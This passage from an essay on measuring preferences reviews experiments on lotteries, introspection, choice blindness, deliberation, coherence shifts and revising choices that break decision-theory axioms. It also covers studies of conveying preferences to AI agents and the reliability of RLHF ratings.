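Bernheim and colleagues ran the most extensive follow-up, with more than 4,000 participants. They studied two other patterns: people's reluctance to take small gambles that pay well on average, and the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a guaranteed prize to a good chance of a bigger one but switch when both chances shrink by the same proportion. When the researchers made it very clear that a task involved no risk, or counted only people who had understood this, both patterns became much weaker in the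 riskless tasks but stayed strong in the risky ones. Confusion therefore seems to account for much of the similarity between lotteries and mirrors, at least for these two patterns. However, many people who understood the riskless tasks still chose badly.

Even if the mirror results hold up fully, they only show that people make a certain mistake when there is a right answer. We can only infer that they make the same mistake with real lotteries, because some of them may also like long shots. No one can build a mirror for the stoma decision, since it would require a version in which we already know what a year of life with a stoma is worth to the patient.

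### Telling a machine what you want

People who hand decisions over to an AI system can communicate their preferences by describing what they want or by letting the system look at their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two. In the paper's example, a traveler asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with a very long layover, which the traveler hadn't thought to rule out.

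In one experiment, 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose on their behalf. They could look at their earlier choices as they wrote, and they had a financial incentive to be clear. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from the old ones, and another copy used only the written instructions.

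The copy with the old choices got 74% right, and the copy with the instructions got 71%. A copy with no information about the person got 65%, so the choices added about nine points and the instructions about six. Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the instructions. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, a copy using them got 73% right, so the useful information could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it. The instructions fell furthest behind the choices for people who often showed the common ratio effect and similar inconsistencies.

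People also had little idea which method worked better for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate copy to act for them, which is not reliably better than chance. This is some evidence for the access thesis, because people misjudged how well their own words matched what they would do.

It is weaker evidence that choices reveal what people really want. Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct if it matches the person's later choice, which was in the same format as the earlier ones. For Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, past choices would probably have predicted later choices well and prices badly. Someone might also write "go for the higher average payoff" and then take the safer lottery when faced with an actual pair. Ellis and Huang would count the instructions as wrong, but the person may endorse that policy and have failed to follow it, as Joe does when he sees the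 cake.

An AI system that has both kinds of information must choose which to follow when they conflict. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. We can't tell from the experiment which model served people better.

### Ratings that may not be preferences

Similar doubts apply to the ratings that companies use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have worked hard on combining these ratings without asking whether the ratings are preferences at all.

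Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several things that a rating might be. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, for example by giving very different scores to routine greetings. The political scientist Philip Converse found something like this in the 1960s, when people who answered the same political questions again after a long gap often gave seemingly random replies. A rater may also construct a preference while reading. Or two raters may understand the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and the other taking it to mean comforting. The remaining ratings reflect real and fairly stable values. Ghafouri and colleagues think such ratings are probably common when one answer is clearly better, but less common when people judge whether something is harmful or politically neutral.

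When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing datasets, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. We would expect a smaller difference if the inconsistency were just random noise that canceled out. So developers' decisions about whose ratings to keep can affect what a model learns to treat as harmful.

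That does not make the filtered verdicts more accurate. Some inconsistent raters may be torn between two things they care about, and removing them leaves a group that finds the question easier than most people do. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass every consistency check. They recommend checking whether raters give the same answer at different times and under different wordings, and whether their ratings predict what they do. These checks can identify answers that deserve less trust, but if a rater calls a reply harmful on Monday and harmless on Friday, we can't tell from the ratings alone which answer is closer to what the rater values.

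## Experiments on introspection and on thinking harder

When someone gives two conflicting answers, an interviewer can ask for the reasons behind each. A patient who refuses a stoma on Monday and accepts one on Friday might explain that on Monday they had just heard a frightening story about leaks. Such explanations help only if people know what influenced them. To test whether they do, psychologists have controlled the possible influences on a judgment and then asked people to explain their judgment.

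### Causes people miss and causes they invent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several such tests. In the best known, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which they thought was the best quality. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all of them said no.

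People also named causes that had no effect. In another test, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect when the researchers later showed it to them.

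Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgments much as a stranger would, by considering what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than by looking inward. These explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

The studies support a narrower conclusion than that. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And each student had read only one version of the extract, so answering the question about the crib required a comparison they could not make from experience.

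*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately report that she felt each pair, hesitated and chose the last one, without knowing that its position had led her to choose it.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about preferences from the stocking study, since the stockings didn't differ in quality. The stoma patient needs to know how much weight they give to avoiding a stoma compared with living longer, but doesn't need to know every cause of their reaction.

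### Knowing one's own weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know how much weight they give each feature of an option when they choose. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these answers with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. Decision scientists who read a description of the homes study had predicted 0.44. In a study of movies, in which participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose, the average correlation was 0.57.

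About half the participants in the homes studies seem to have relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. Participants might also have inferred their weights from remembered choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them to guess the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so the people who made the choices seem to have known something about their weights that observers could not infer from the choices.

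Carlson (2023) reports similar accuracy when people described their social motives, except that those whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others. A patient who thinks a brave person would not mind a stoma might likewise misreport how much they would mind having one.

In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of 471 participants gave a ranking whose top matched what their choices implied. But each participant made only 27 choices between foods that differed in nine ways, so the estimates of what drove their choices must have been rough.

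The results for homes are the best evidence here against a general version of the access thesis. People can often report their weights when the features have names, appear together on a screen and vary over many choices. Participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. A patient has none of these advantages, and may never have traded bodily privacy against years of life. Even a perfect correlation would show only that people can describe the choices they made. Someone who always picked the biggest home could report this correctly and still regret the long drive to work.

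### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test people's explanations more directly. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected before they gave their explanation. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reports that participants missed the great majority of these swaps, which the researchers call choice blindness. Some explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

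They repeated the trick at a supermarket with jam and tea. Shoppers chose between two flavors, then took another taste of what they thought was their choice and explained why they liked it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and fewer than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

People also miss changes to their answers to moral questions, which may matter more to them than which jam they get. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in a park a survey asking them to rate their agreement with 12 statements. A hidden slip of paper on the first page came off when people turned the page. When they turned back to discuss their answers, two statements had changed to their opposites, but the ratings were the same. Someone who had opposed government surveillance of email might now appear to support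 it.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. Independent raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own view at least once. People with more extreme opinions were more likely to notice a reversal, but they still missed nearly a third when their rating was at the very end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more of the reversals than others did.

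These people may still have had opinions. The experimenter had just read the altered position back to them as their own, and the ratings were in their own handwriting, so those who trusted the record may have tried to work out what they must have meant. Hall and colleagues hesitate to say that half the Swedish population has no real attitudes on prominent moral issues. It is safer to conclude that a fluent, sensible explanation is weak evidence that a person held the view before being asked to explain it.

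### Whether the false choice lasts

In one experiment, the swap affected participants' later choices and ratings as well as their explanations. When they chose between the same pairs of faces a second time, they picked their original choice again 93% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 56% of the time after a swap. They also gave higher ratings to the faces they wrongly thought they had chosen, even when they saw each face separately.

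The results for politics are less consistent. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, researchers altered people's survey answers so that the answers seemed to favor the opposing coalition. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. Johansson and colleagues report that 10% of participants then switched their voting intention to the other side and 22% went from clear support for one side to being undecided.

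*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) also found choice blindness in Argentina, but found no change in how people intended to vote. Participants were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that their original opinion still had some effect. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, "at least momentarily".

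Some of the lasting effect may come from memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants later tried to recall their answers to a questionnaire, some of which the experimenters had altered. When participants had missed an alteration, they remembered their answer as closer to the false version 68% of the time, whereas they misreported only 19% of their unaltered answers. A person who repeats a false answer may therefore be trying to stay consistent with a choice they wrongly remember making. Even so, if a clerk ticks the wrong treatment and the doctor asks why the patient wants it, the patient could come up with good reasons and leave believing them.

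### Jams and posters

If people can produce reasons for choices they never made, asking them for reasons before they choose could also mislead them. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this in 1991 with five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Some students tasted the jams and rated them. Others first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The average correlation between a student's ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for those who only rated the jams and 0.11 for those who gave reasons.

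Wilson and Schooler thought that people who analyze their reasons focus on features that sound like good explanations, such as how chunky a jam is, and then change their ratings to fit. The experiment shows that writing reasons changed the ratings, but not whether the new ratings were worse for the students themselves, since students need not like what experts like.

*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) describes a later study by Wilson and colleagues in which participants chose an art poster to take home, some of them after listing their reasons for liking or disliking each one. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, those who had listed reasons were less satisfied with their posters. The participants judged the result by their own tastes, which is a better standard and gives more direct evidence of harm. But people's immediate reaction to a picture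 is much of what they want to know when choosing a poster, and nobody had to understand any technical facts.

### Thinking hard for a few seconds

Nordgren and Dijksterhuis then asked whether deliberation also makes people's judgments less stable. In their first four experiments, students rated the same items twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. The researchers told some students to think hard and find clear reasons for each rating, and others to go with their first impression. They measured how far the two ratings differed on a 50-point scale.

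| Items | Students | Average difference after deliberating | Average difference with first impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |
| Apartments with nine features | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 |
| Apartments with three features | the same 90 | 4.54 | 4.91 |

The jellybean experiment included a third group with no instructions about how to decide. Their ratings differed by 3.44, close to the figure for the first-impression group, so deliberation seems to have made ratings less consistent than usual. The paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Students who deliberated were no better at telling good paintings from bad ones.

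Nordgren and Dijksterhuis suggest that deliberation draws attention to a few features at a time, and that people may focus on different ones on each occasion. With only three features, they can attend to all of them at once. A fifth experiment, with 93 students, supports this explanation. Students who judged Chinese characters only by their symmetry had an average difference of 5.61, compared with 7.25 for those who considered five features.

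These results are not strong enough to rely on heavily. In the first session of the first experiment, students who deliberated spent an average of 4.6 seconds on each character, while the others spent 2.4. We can learn little from a two-second difference about what a week of thought would do for a patient. Several results also only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if the true effects were as large as the measured ones, five significant results in a row would be unlikely, so the measured effects are probably larger than the true ones.

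Consistency is also a limited goal. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis point out that someone who judges apartments only by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen will give the same answer every time if they count correctly.

### Whether the mind decides better when distracted

In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued that people choose better between complex options if they think about something else before deciding, because unconscious thought can weigh many features at once. In a typical experiment, participants read about four cars with 12 features each. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes while others solved anagrams. The distracted group more often chose the car with the most good features.

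This claim has not held up. In *On making the right choice* (2015), Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested it with 399 participants and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the results of earlier studies and found that the apparent advantage came mostly from small, unreliable samples.

The failure removes an important argument for trusting gut feelings about complicated decisions. A patient comparing treatments by survival, recurrence, bowel function and recovery time should not expect to decide better after a distraction such as a crossword. The failure does not refute the jam and poster studies, which compared giving reasons with simply responding.

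### How a slight leaning grows

People's reasons can also change while they are deciding. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, observed this with 80 students who imagined choosing between two jobs. The students first rated how desirable and important various job features were. They then learned that one job offered a short commute and a private office, while the other offered a higher salary and more vacation.

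The researchers then told students that one job was in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. For half the students, the job with the short commute had the good location, and 92% of them chose it. For the other half, the higher-paying job had the good location, and 72% chose that one. When students rated the other features again, their ratings had shifted in favor of the job they had chosen. Those who chose the job with the short commute now thought commuting time and a private office mattered more. The location had indirectly changed how much students cared about the commute, even though a fun neighborhood doesn't make 40 minutes in traffic any worse.

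Simon and colleagues call this a coherence shift. They explain it with a network in which reasons and options influence each other. A reason strengthens the option it favors, and a stronger option strengthens the reasons for it and weakens the reasons against it, until the network settles.

An invented example shows how this could affect a patient. Suppose the patient starts by giving privacy a weight of 55 and long life a weight of 45. With each round of thought, the larger weight grows by a tenth of the gap between them and the smaller one shrinks by the same amount. The weights are 56 and 44 after one round, and about 62 and 38 after five. A second patient who started at 45 and 55 would end at about 38 and 62. The two patients started close together and learned nothing new, but each now seems to have a clear preference.

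Psychologists had often assumed that such changes happen only after a decision, when people justify what they have done. To test this, Simon and colleagues ran another experiment without the difference in location. They told students to delay their decision because one of the employers might soon disappear in a takeover. Students rated the features again before anyone asked which job they were leaning toward. The ratings of those who leaned toward the higher-paying job had already shifted in its favor. Their combined score for the features, in which lower numbers favored that job, fell from −0.11 to −0.23 before the final choice and to −0.27 after it. Students who leaned toward the other job showed no reliable change until they had decided.

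The shifts can happen even when people are not trying to decide. Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, gave students a legal case about a company suing an investor who had criticized it online. Before the students gave a verdict, their views on separate questions, such as the investor's motive and whether the internet resembles a newspaper, moved toward supporting the same side. This also happened when students had only tried to memorize or understand the case. In the experiment where they delayed their verdict, they split almost evenly between the two sides, yet 93% were at least moderately confident. In earlier work on the same case, students who had reached a verdict had trouble recalling their previous ratings of the arguments, so people may not notice that their reasons have changed.

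### Finding a preference or making one

These shifts may occur because people start with only a rough idea of what each option is worth to them and improve it by thinking. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* describes models in which people have access only to a noisy version of an option's value at any moment. If so, the changed ratings could be more accurate. Alternatively, people may exaggerate whatever supports their current leaning so that they can stop deciding.

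Before comparing these interpretations, researchers have to show that preferences changed. For decades, they asked people to rate items, choose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected item's fell. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this can happen even when preferences never change. Suppose two snacks are worth 55 and 45 to a person, who by chance first rates both at 50. The person chooses the better one and then rates both accurately. The ratings have moved 10 points apart only because the first ones were wrong.

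Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, used simulations to check that it could not fully explain their results. They asked 178 people to rate 100 snacks, choose between them in pairs and rate them all again. In two versions of the task, people also rated both snacks while choosing, and by then the two ratings had moved apart by an average of 4.0 points in one version and 6.5 in the other, on a 100-point scale. Only about 2 points of this remained in the final ratings.

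Lee and Holyoak think that people both refine their estimates and temporarily exaggerate the difference between the options to make the choice easier. They found that people's final ratings matched their choices better than their initial ratings did, and that people whose ratings moved further apart chose faster and with more confidence. But the match would also have improved if people had adjusted their ratings to fit their choices. Speed and confidence don't distinguish refinement from exaggeration either, since both would make choosing easier.

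Work by Moshe Glickman and colleagues, which Lee and Holyoak discuss, provides better support for refinement. In the model that best explained people's choices, people gave extra weight to new evidence when it agreed with the evidence just before it, and this made their choices more accurate. Such a bias can evidently help when people's impressions are noisy.

However, some shifts cannot be refinements. Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to see, and asked them to choose one. The screen actually showed only meaningless strings of letters. The researchers then showed them two destinations and said which one they had "chosen". Participants later rated that destination higher, although they had not compared the two when they chose. The swapped-face experiments support the same conclusion, because people came to favor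 the face they had originally rejected.

If a shift in preference is a real improvement in someone's estimate, it should last beyond the decision. Simon (2008) studied whether constructed preferences stay stable over time, and Lee and Holyoak report that the shifts in that research faded after 15 minutes of other tasks. Part of the effect in Lee and Holyoak's own study remained, which could be refinement or a lasting effect of having chosen. To tell which, researchers would need to test whether the later ratings better predict how much people enjoy the snacks.

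### What to think about, and when

Thinking harder is most useful when it can correct an identifiable mistake. For example, someone can realize that the larger dinnerware set contains everything in the smaller one, or that a frightening memory of a leaking bag is weak evidence about modern bags. Thinking harder also seems safer when people can name the features that matter and consider them all at once, as with the apartments that had only three.

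Asking people to justify a reaction is riskier when they find it hard to put into words. A patient can easily repeat a survival figure but may struggle to explain why a stoma feels unbearable. If the doctor asks for reasons, the patient might give the figure more weight just because it is easier to say. The doctor could instead check whether the dread rests on false beliefs, and accept that the patient may not be able to explain any dread that remains. Careful thought can also be exploited to influence a decision. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis suggest that a car dealer could encourage a buyer to deliberate while stressing the car's one good feature.

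Simon and colleagues suggest that a formal procedure could help people see how far their preferences shift. The patient could write down how much each outcome matters before learning what each treatment offers, and again after reaching a tentative decision. If privacy matters much more the second time, the patient can ask whether they learned something about living with a stoma or only started to favor one of the treatments. Part of a shift can fade within minutes, so it would also make sense to rate the outcomes again the next day.

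## Experiments that show people their own inconsistencies

When people give conflicting answers, a researcher can show them the conflict and let them decide what to change. Economists use "untutored choice" for a choice made before anyone points out a problem, and "reconsidered choice" for one made afterwards. If people drop an answer after seeing the conflict, they may have made a mistake. If they keep both answers, they may not accept the rule that makes them conflict.

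### Savage's second thoughts

Leonard Savage was a statistician whose rules for rational choice underlie much of modern decision theory. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some gambles, and Savage's answers broke his own rules. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage described the problem as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
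|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage preferred A to B and D to C, as many people do. A guarantees a fortune, while B carries a small risk of getting nothing. C and D offer nearly the same chance of winning, but D's prize is five times as large.

Nobody who maximizes expected utility can prefer both A to B and D to C. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of u, and $2,500,000 a utility of v. Preferring A to B then requires u > 0.10v + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10v. Preferring D to C requires the opposite, 0.10v > 0.11u.

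Choosing A and D violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Savage asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He decided he would not, so he kept A and switched from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he granted that in one important sense preferences can't be wrong.

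Patients could make similar choices. Suppose someone would accept a stoma to reduce the risk of recurrence from 1% to zero, but not from 11% to 10%. If they would mind the stoma equally whether or not the cancer came back, these choices conflict in the same way.

Savage could see from the sure-thing principle that his choices conflicted, but the principle did not determine which one to change. He could have restored consistency by keeping D and switching from A to B. To decide which choice to change, he needed a further judgment, that he would rather keep the $500,000.

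Allais thought the original choices were reasonable, and one way to defend them is to take regret into account. Someone who chooses B and wins nothing knows that they turned down a certain fortune. Suppose u is 100 and v is 111. If winning nothing always counts as 0, B is worth 100.1, slightly more than A's 100, and D is worth 11.1, slightly more than C's 11. But if winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune counts as −20, B is worth only 99.9, so A is better than B, while D is still better than C. Savage's table weakens this defense because it shows that someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing D has also missed out on $500,000. The defense works better when people see only the odds, since those who choose D and win nothing can tell themselves that they would probably have won nothing with C either.

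### Reading the arguments

Most people need more help than Savage did to see the conflict. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes several attempts to explain principles of decision theory to people and see whether they change their choices. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make choices and read arguments for and against five such principles. He then discussed the principles with them for about half an hour and let them revise their choices. Most of their choices fitted the principles either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that he might have unintentionally steered the executives.

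In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that many participants kept violating the sure-thing principle after reading an argument for it. The study had only 29 participants, though, and their choices were hypothetical.

In another experiment, people read arguments for both sides before they chose. They rated the argument against Savage's principle as more convincing, yet in Allais's problem most of them made choices that fitted expected utility. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to rate 20 rules for making decisions, and found that they also often chose in ways that contradicted the rules they had rated highly. So people who break a rule may still accept it, and people who obey it may not find the arguments for it convincing.

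In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, Humphrey and Kruse (2024) tested whether "preaching" the sure-thing principle would lead people to follow it, using 147 participants and real payments. Many people still broke it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) say in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that the choices showed a systematic violation only after people had read the arguments. Some participants may have learned a new reason to break the principle. Humphrey and Kruse reported more evidence in 2025 that people often keep choices that break it.

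### Choosing the rules first

An argument written by an expert puts pressure on people to agree. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to reduce this pressure by having participants choose the rules themselves before seeing any lotteries. The researchers could then show participants a conflict between two things they had said they wanted.

The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. They saw each rule as a diagram in which colored circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a later choice for them or to choose for themselves. Some of these decisions determined their pay, so they had a reason to accept only rules they liked.

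The rules included six axioms, which are basic requirements in theories of rational choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each axiom with a control rule that recommended the opposite. Under the control for transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. Participants wanted the axioms about 85% of the time and the control rules only about 10% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to every rule.

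They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because such choices often lead people to break the axioms. Wanting an axiom did not help people follow it. They broke the axioms they wanted 30% of the time and the others 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had wanted to follow. In the paper's example, someone chooses a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. Without the $7 lottery, the same person chooses the 40% chance of $6. This breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice. The $7 lottery is clearly worse than the $10 one, and may have made the $10 one look better. Participants could change either choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave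 everything alone.

| Axiom | What it requires | Changed lottery choices to fit | Gave up the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option you didn't choose doesn't change your choice | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency | You make the same choice each time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
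| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change your choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change your choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | You choose the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All violations | | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the remaining cases, people made some other change. The overall figure of 47% depends on how many lotteries tested each axiom, and dominance alone accounted for 194 of the 468 violations. If all six axioms counted equally, the figure would be about 57%.

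Nielsen and Rehbeck call choices that violate an axiom mistakes if the person would change them after understanding the axiom and its implications. They think many of the original lottery choices were mistakes. When people resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and an axiom, they changed the choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% when the conflict was with a control rule.

People may have left conflicts alone partly because they were tired. They left them alone 31% of the time at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. That increase might be chance, but in another version of the experiment, in which people had more conflicts to review, the rate rose from 33% to 65%.

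The results for dominance suggest that some people also failed to understand the conflict. Dominance was the most popular axiom. 90% of participants wanted to follow it, and few people would knowingly choose a lottery with worse chances all round. Yet participants left about half of their conflicts with dominance unresolved. If people can overlook a clearly worse lottery even after an explanation, we can't assume that those who keep breaking independence have understood it and rejected it.

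### Reanalyzing the revisions

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data from the same 110 people. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated violations by the same person as if they came from different people, and had given more weight to axioms tested with more lotteries. Bayle and colleagues accounted for each person giving several answers and examined each axiom separately. They confirmed that people wanted to follow the axioms far more than the control rules. But transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives were the only axioms for which people were reliably more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its control.

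This does not show that people reject the other four rules, because so few participants wanted the control rules that there was often almost nothing to compare. People broke the control for consistency only seven times and the control for branch independence eight times. They revised 79% of their violations of consistency itself, which suggests that they did not reject it.

The evidence on independence is stronger because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31%. So we can learn little from these revisions about whether people think independence is a good rule.

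Participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were also more likely to side with the axiom. They changed their lottery choices 36% of the time and gave up independence 17% of the time, while those who scored above average did the two about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people may use a rule to help with choices they find difficult. That would be sensible, but it would not mean that these people had discovered an error the way Savage did.

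Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who wanted to follow the axiom but had broken it revised an average of 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for the control rule. The difference is reliable, but much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the same calculation gave 71% and 17%. In the new experiment, 51% of people also wanted to follow the control rule, which requires switching away from their favorite option when another option disappears. Some of them probably misunderstood it.

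Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject independence but see violations of transitivity as mistakes. They also suggest that some axioms are too complex for people to recognize when they have broken them. The second explanation seems safer, and it would mean that showing people a conflict helps least with the rules they find hardest to follow.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

Benjamin and colleagues also objected that a simple rule can look attractive in the abstract, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment gave people no reasons to break it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues tried to correct this in an experiment they report in the 2026 version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the control rules, which might make any other rule look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants". Participants could revisit every choice, including those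 that didn't conflict with an axiom, and saw all the choices relevant to an axiom together. The researchers also used lotteries in which someone might break an axiom to avoid regret, for example a pair where one random draw determines what both would pay.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

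Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9, compared with 38% for Lottery 2. Dominance therefore requires choosing Lottery 1. But in the last column, someone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and sees that they could have had €30. A person who would hate that outcome might prefer Lottery 2.

The 237 participants in the main experiment wanted dominance 83% of the time, transitivity 68%, and branch independence only 40%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person had broken the axiom from the start and ended up neither wanting nor obeying it. Of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions, about 70% were intentional.

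Herweg and colleagues report that about 23% of all participants rejected at least one axiom, or 52% of those they could classify. About 11% never broke an axiom, and another 11% broke axioms only by mistake. More than half gave answers that fit none of these groups.

"Intentional" may also be too strong. Someone who declines a choice assistant, breaks the axiom and then changes nothing counts as having broken it on purpose. But people may decline help because they like choosing for themselves, or because they expect to follow the axiom anyway. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had wanted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance. The two studies' results therefore differ partly because they count different people.

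Another 112 people saw the same lotteries with the amounts listed in increasing order and no information about how the payoffs lined up. None of them broke dominance, compared with 52% in the main experiment, perhaps because they found the worse lottery easier to spot or had less reason to fear regret. But they broke transitivity and branch independence more often than people in the main experiment, and most of the clear cases still counted as intentional. If people had mainly been trying to avoid regret, we would expect fewer violations when they could not see what they might miss.

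### Choices about retirement

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical investment choices, and never stated a general rule. They described each outcome as the amount the student could spend every year after age 65. At 35, the investor chooses between a safe and a risky option. If they choose the risky one, they find out whether it went well and then, at 50, choose between safe and risky again. The researchers showed parts of this decision in seven ways, which gave 37 choices in all.

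Some of these choices differed only in presentation. For example, one plan offers an even chance of entering either of two gambles. One gamble pays $108,000 or $52,000 with equal probability, and the other pays $225,000 or $108,000 with equal probability. This works out to a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. Students often changed their ranking of two plans when they saw the odds combined this way.

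The researchers showed students their conflicting choices side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. Students could keep both choices, change either one or change both. After two to four weeks, 237 of them returned and repeated the whole procedure. The table shows how often these students gave conflicting answers, as a percentage of possible conflicts.

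| Type of conflict | Untutored choices | End of second session |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that form a circle | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Choosing differently when the odds are combined | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Choosing differently step by step and between whole plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| Choosing differently between plans and the lotteries they produce | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Choosing differently after seeing what else could have happened | 12.9% | 3.8% |
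| Choosing differently before knowing whether a choice will arise | 12.3% | 6.1% |
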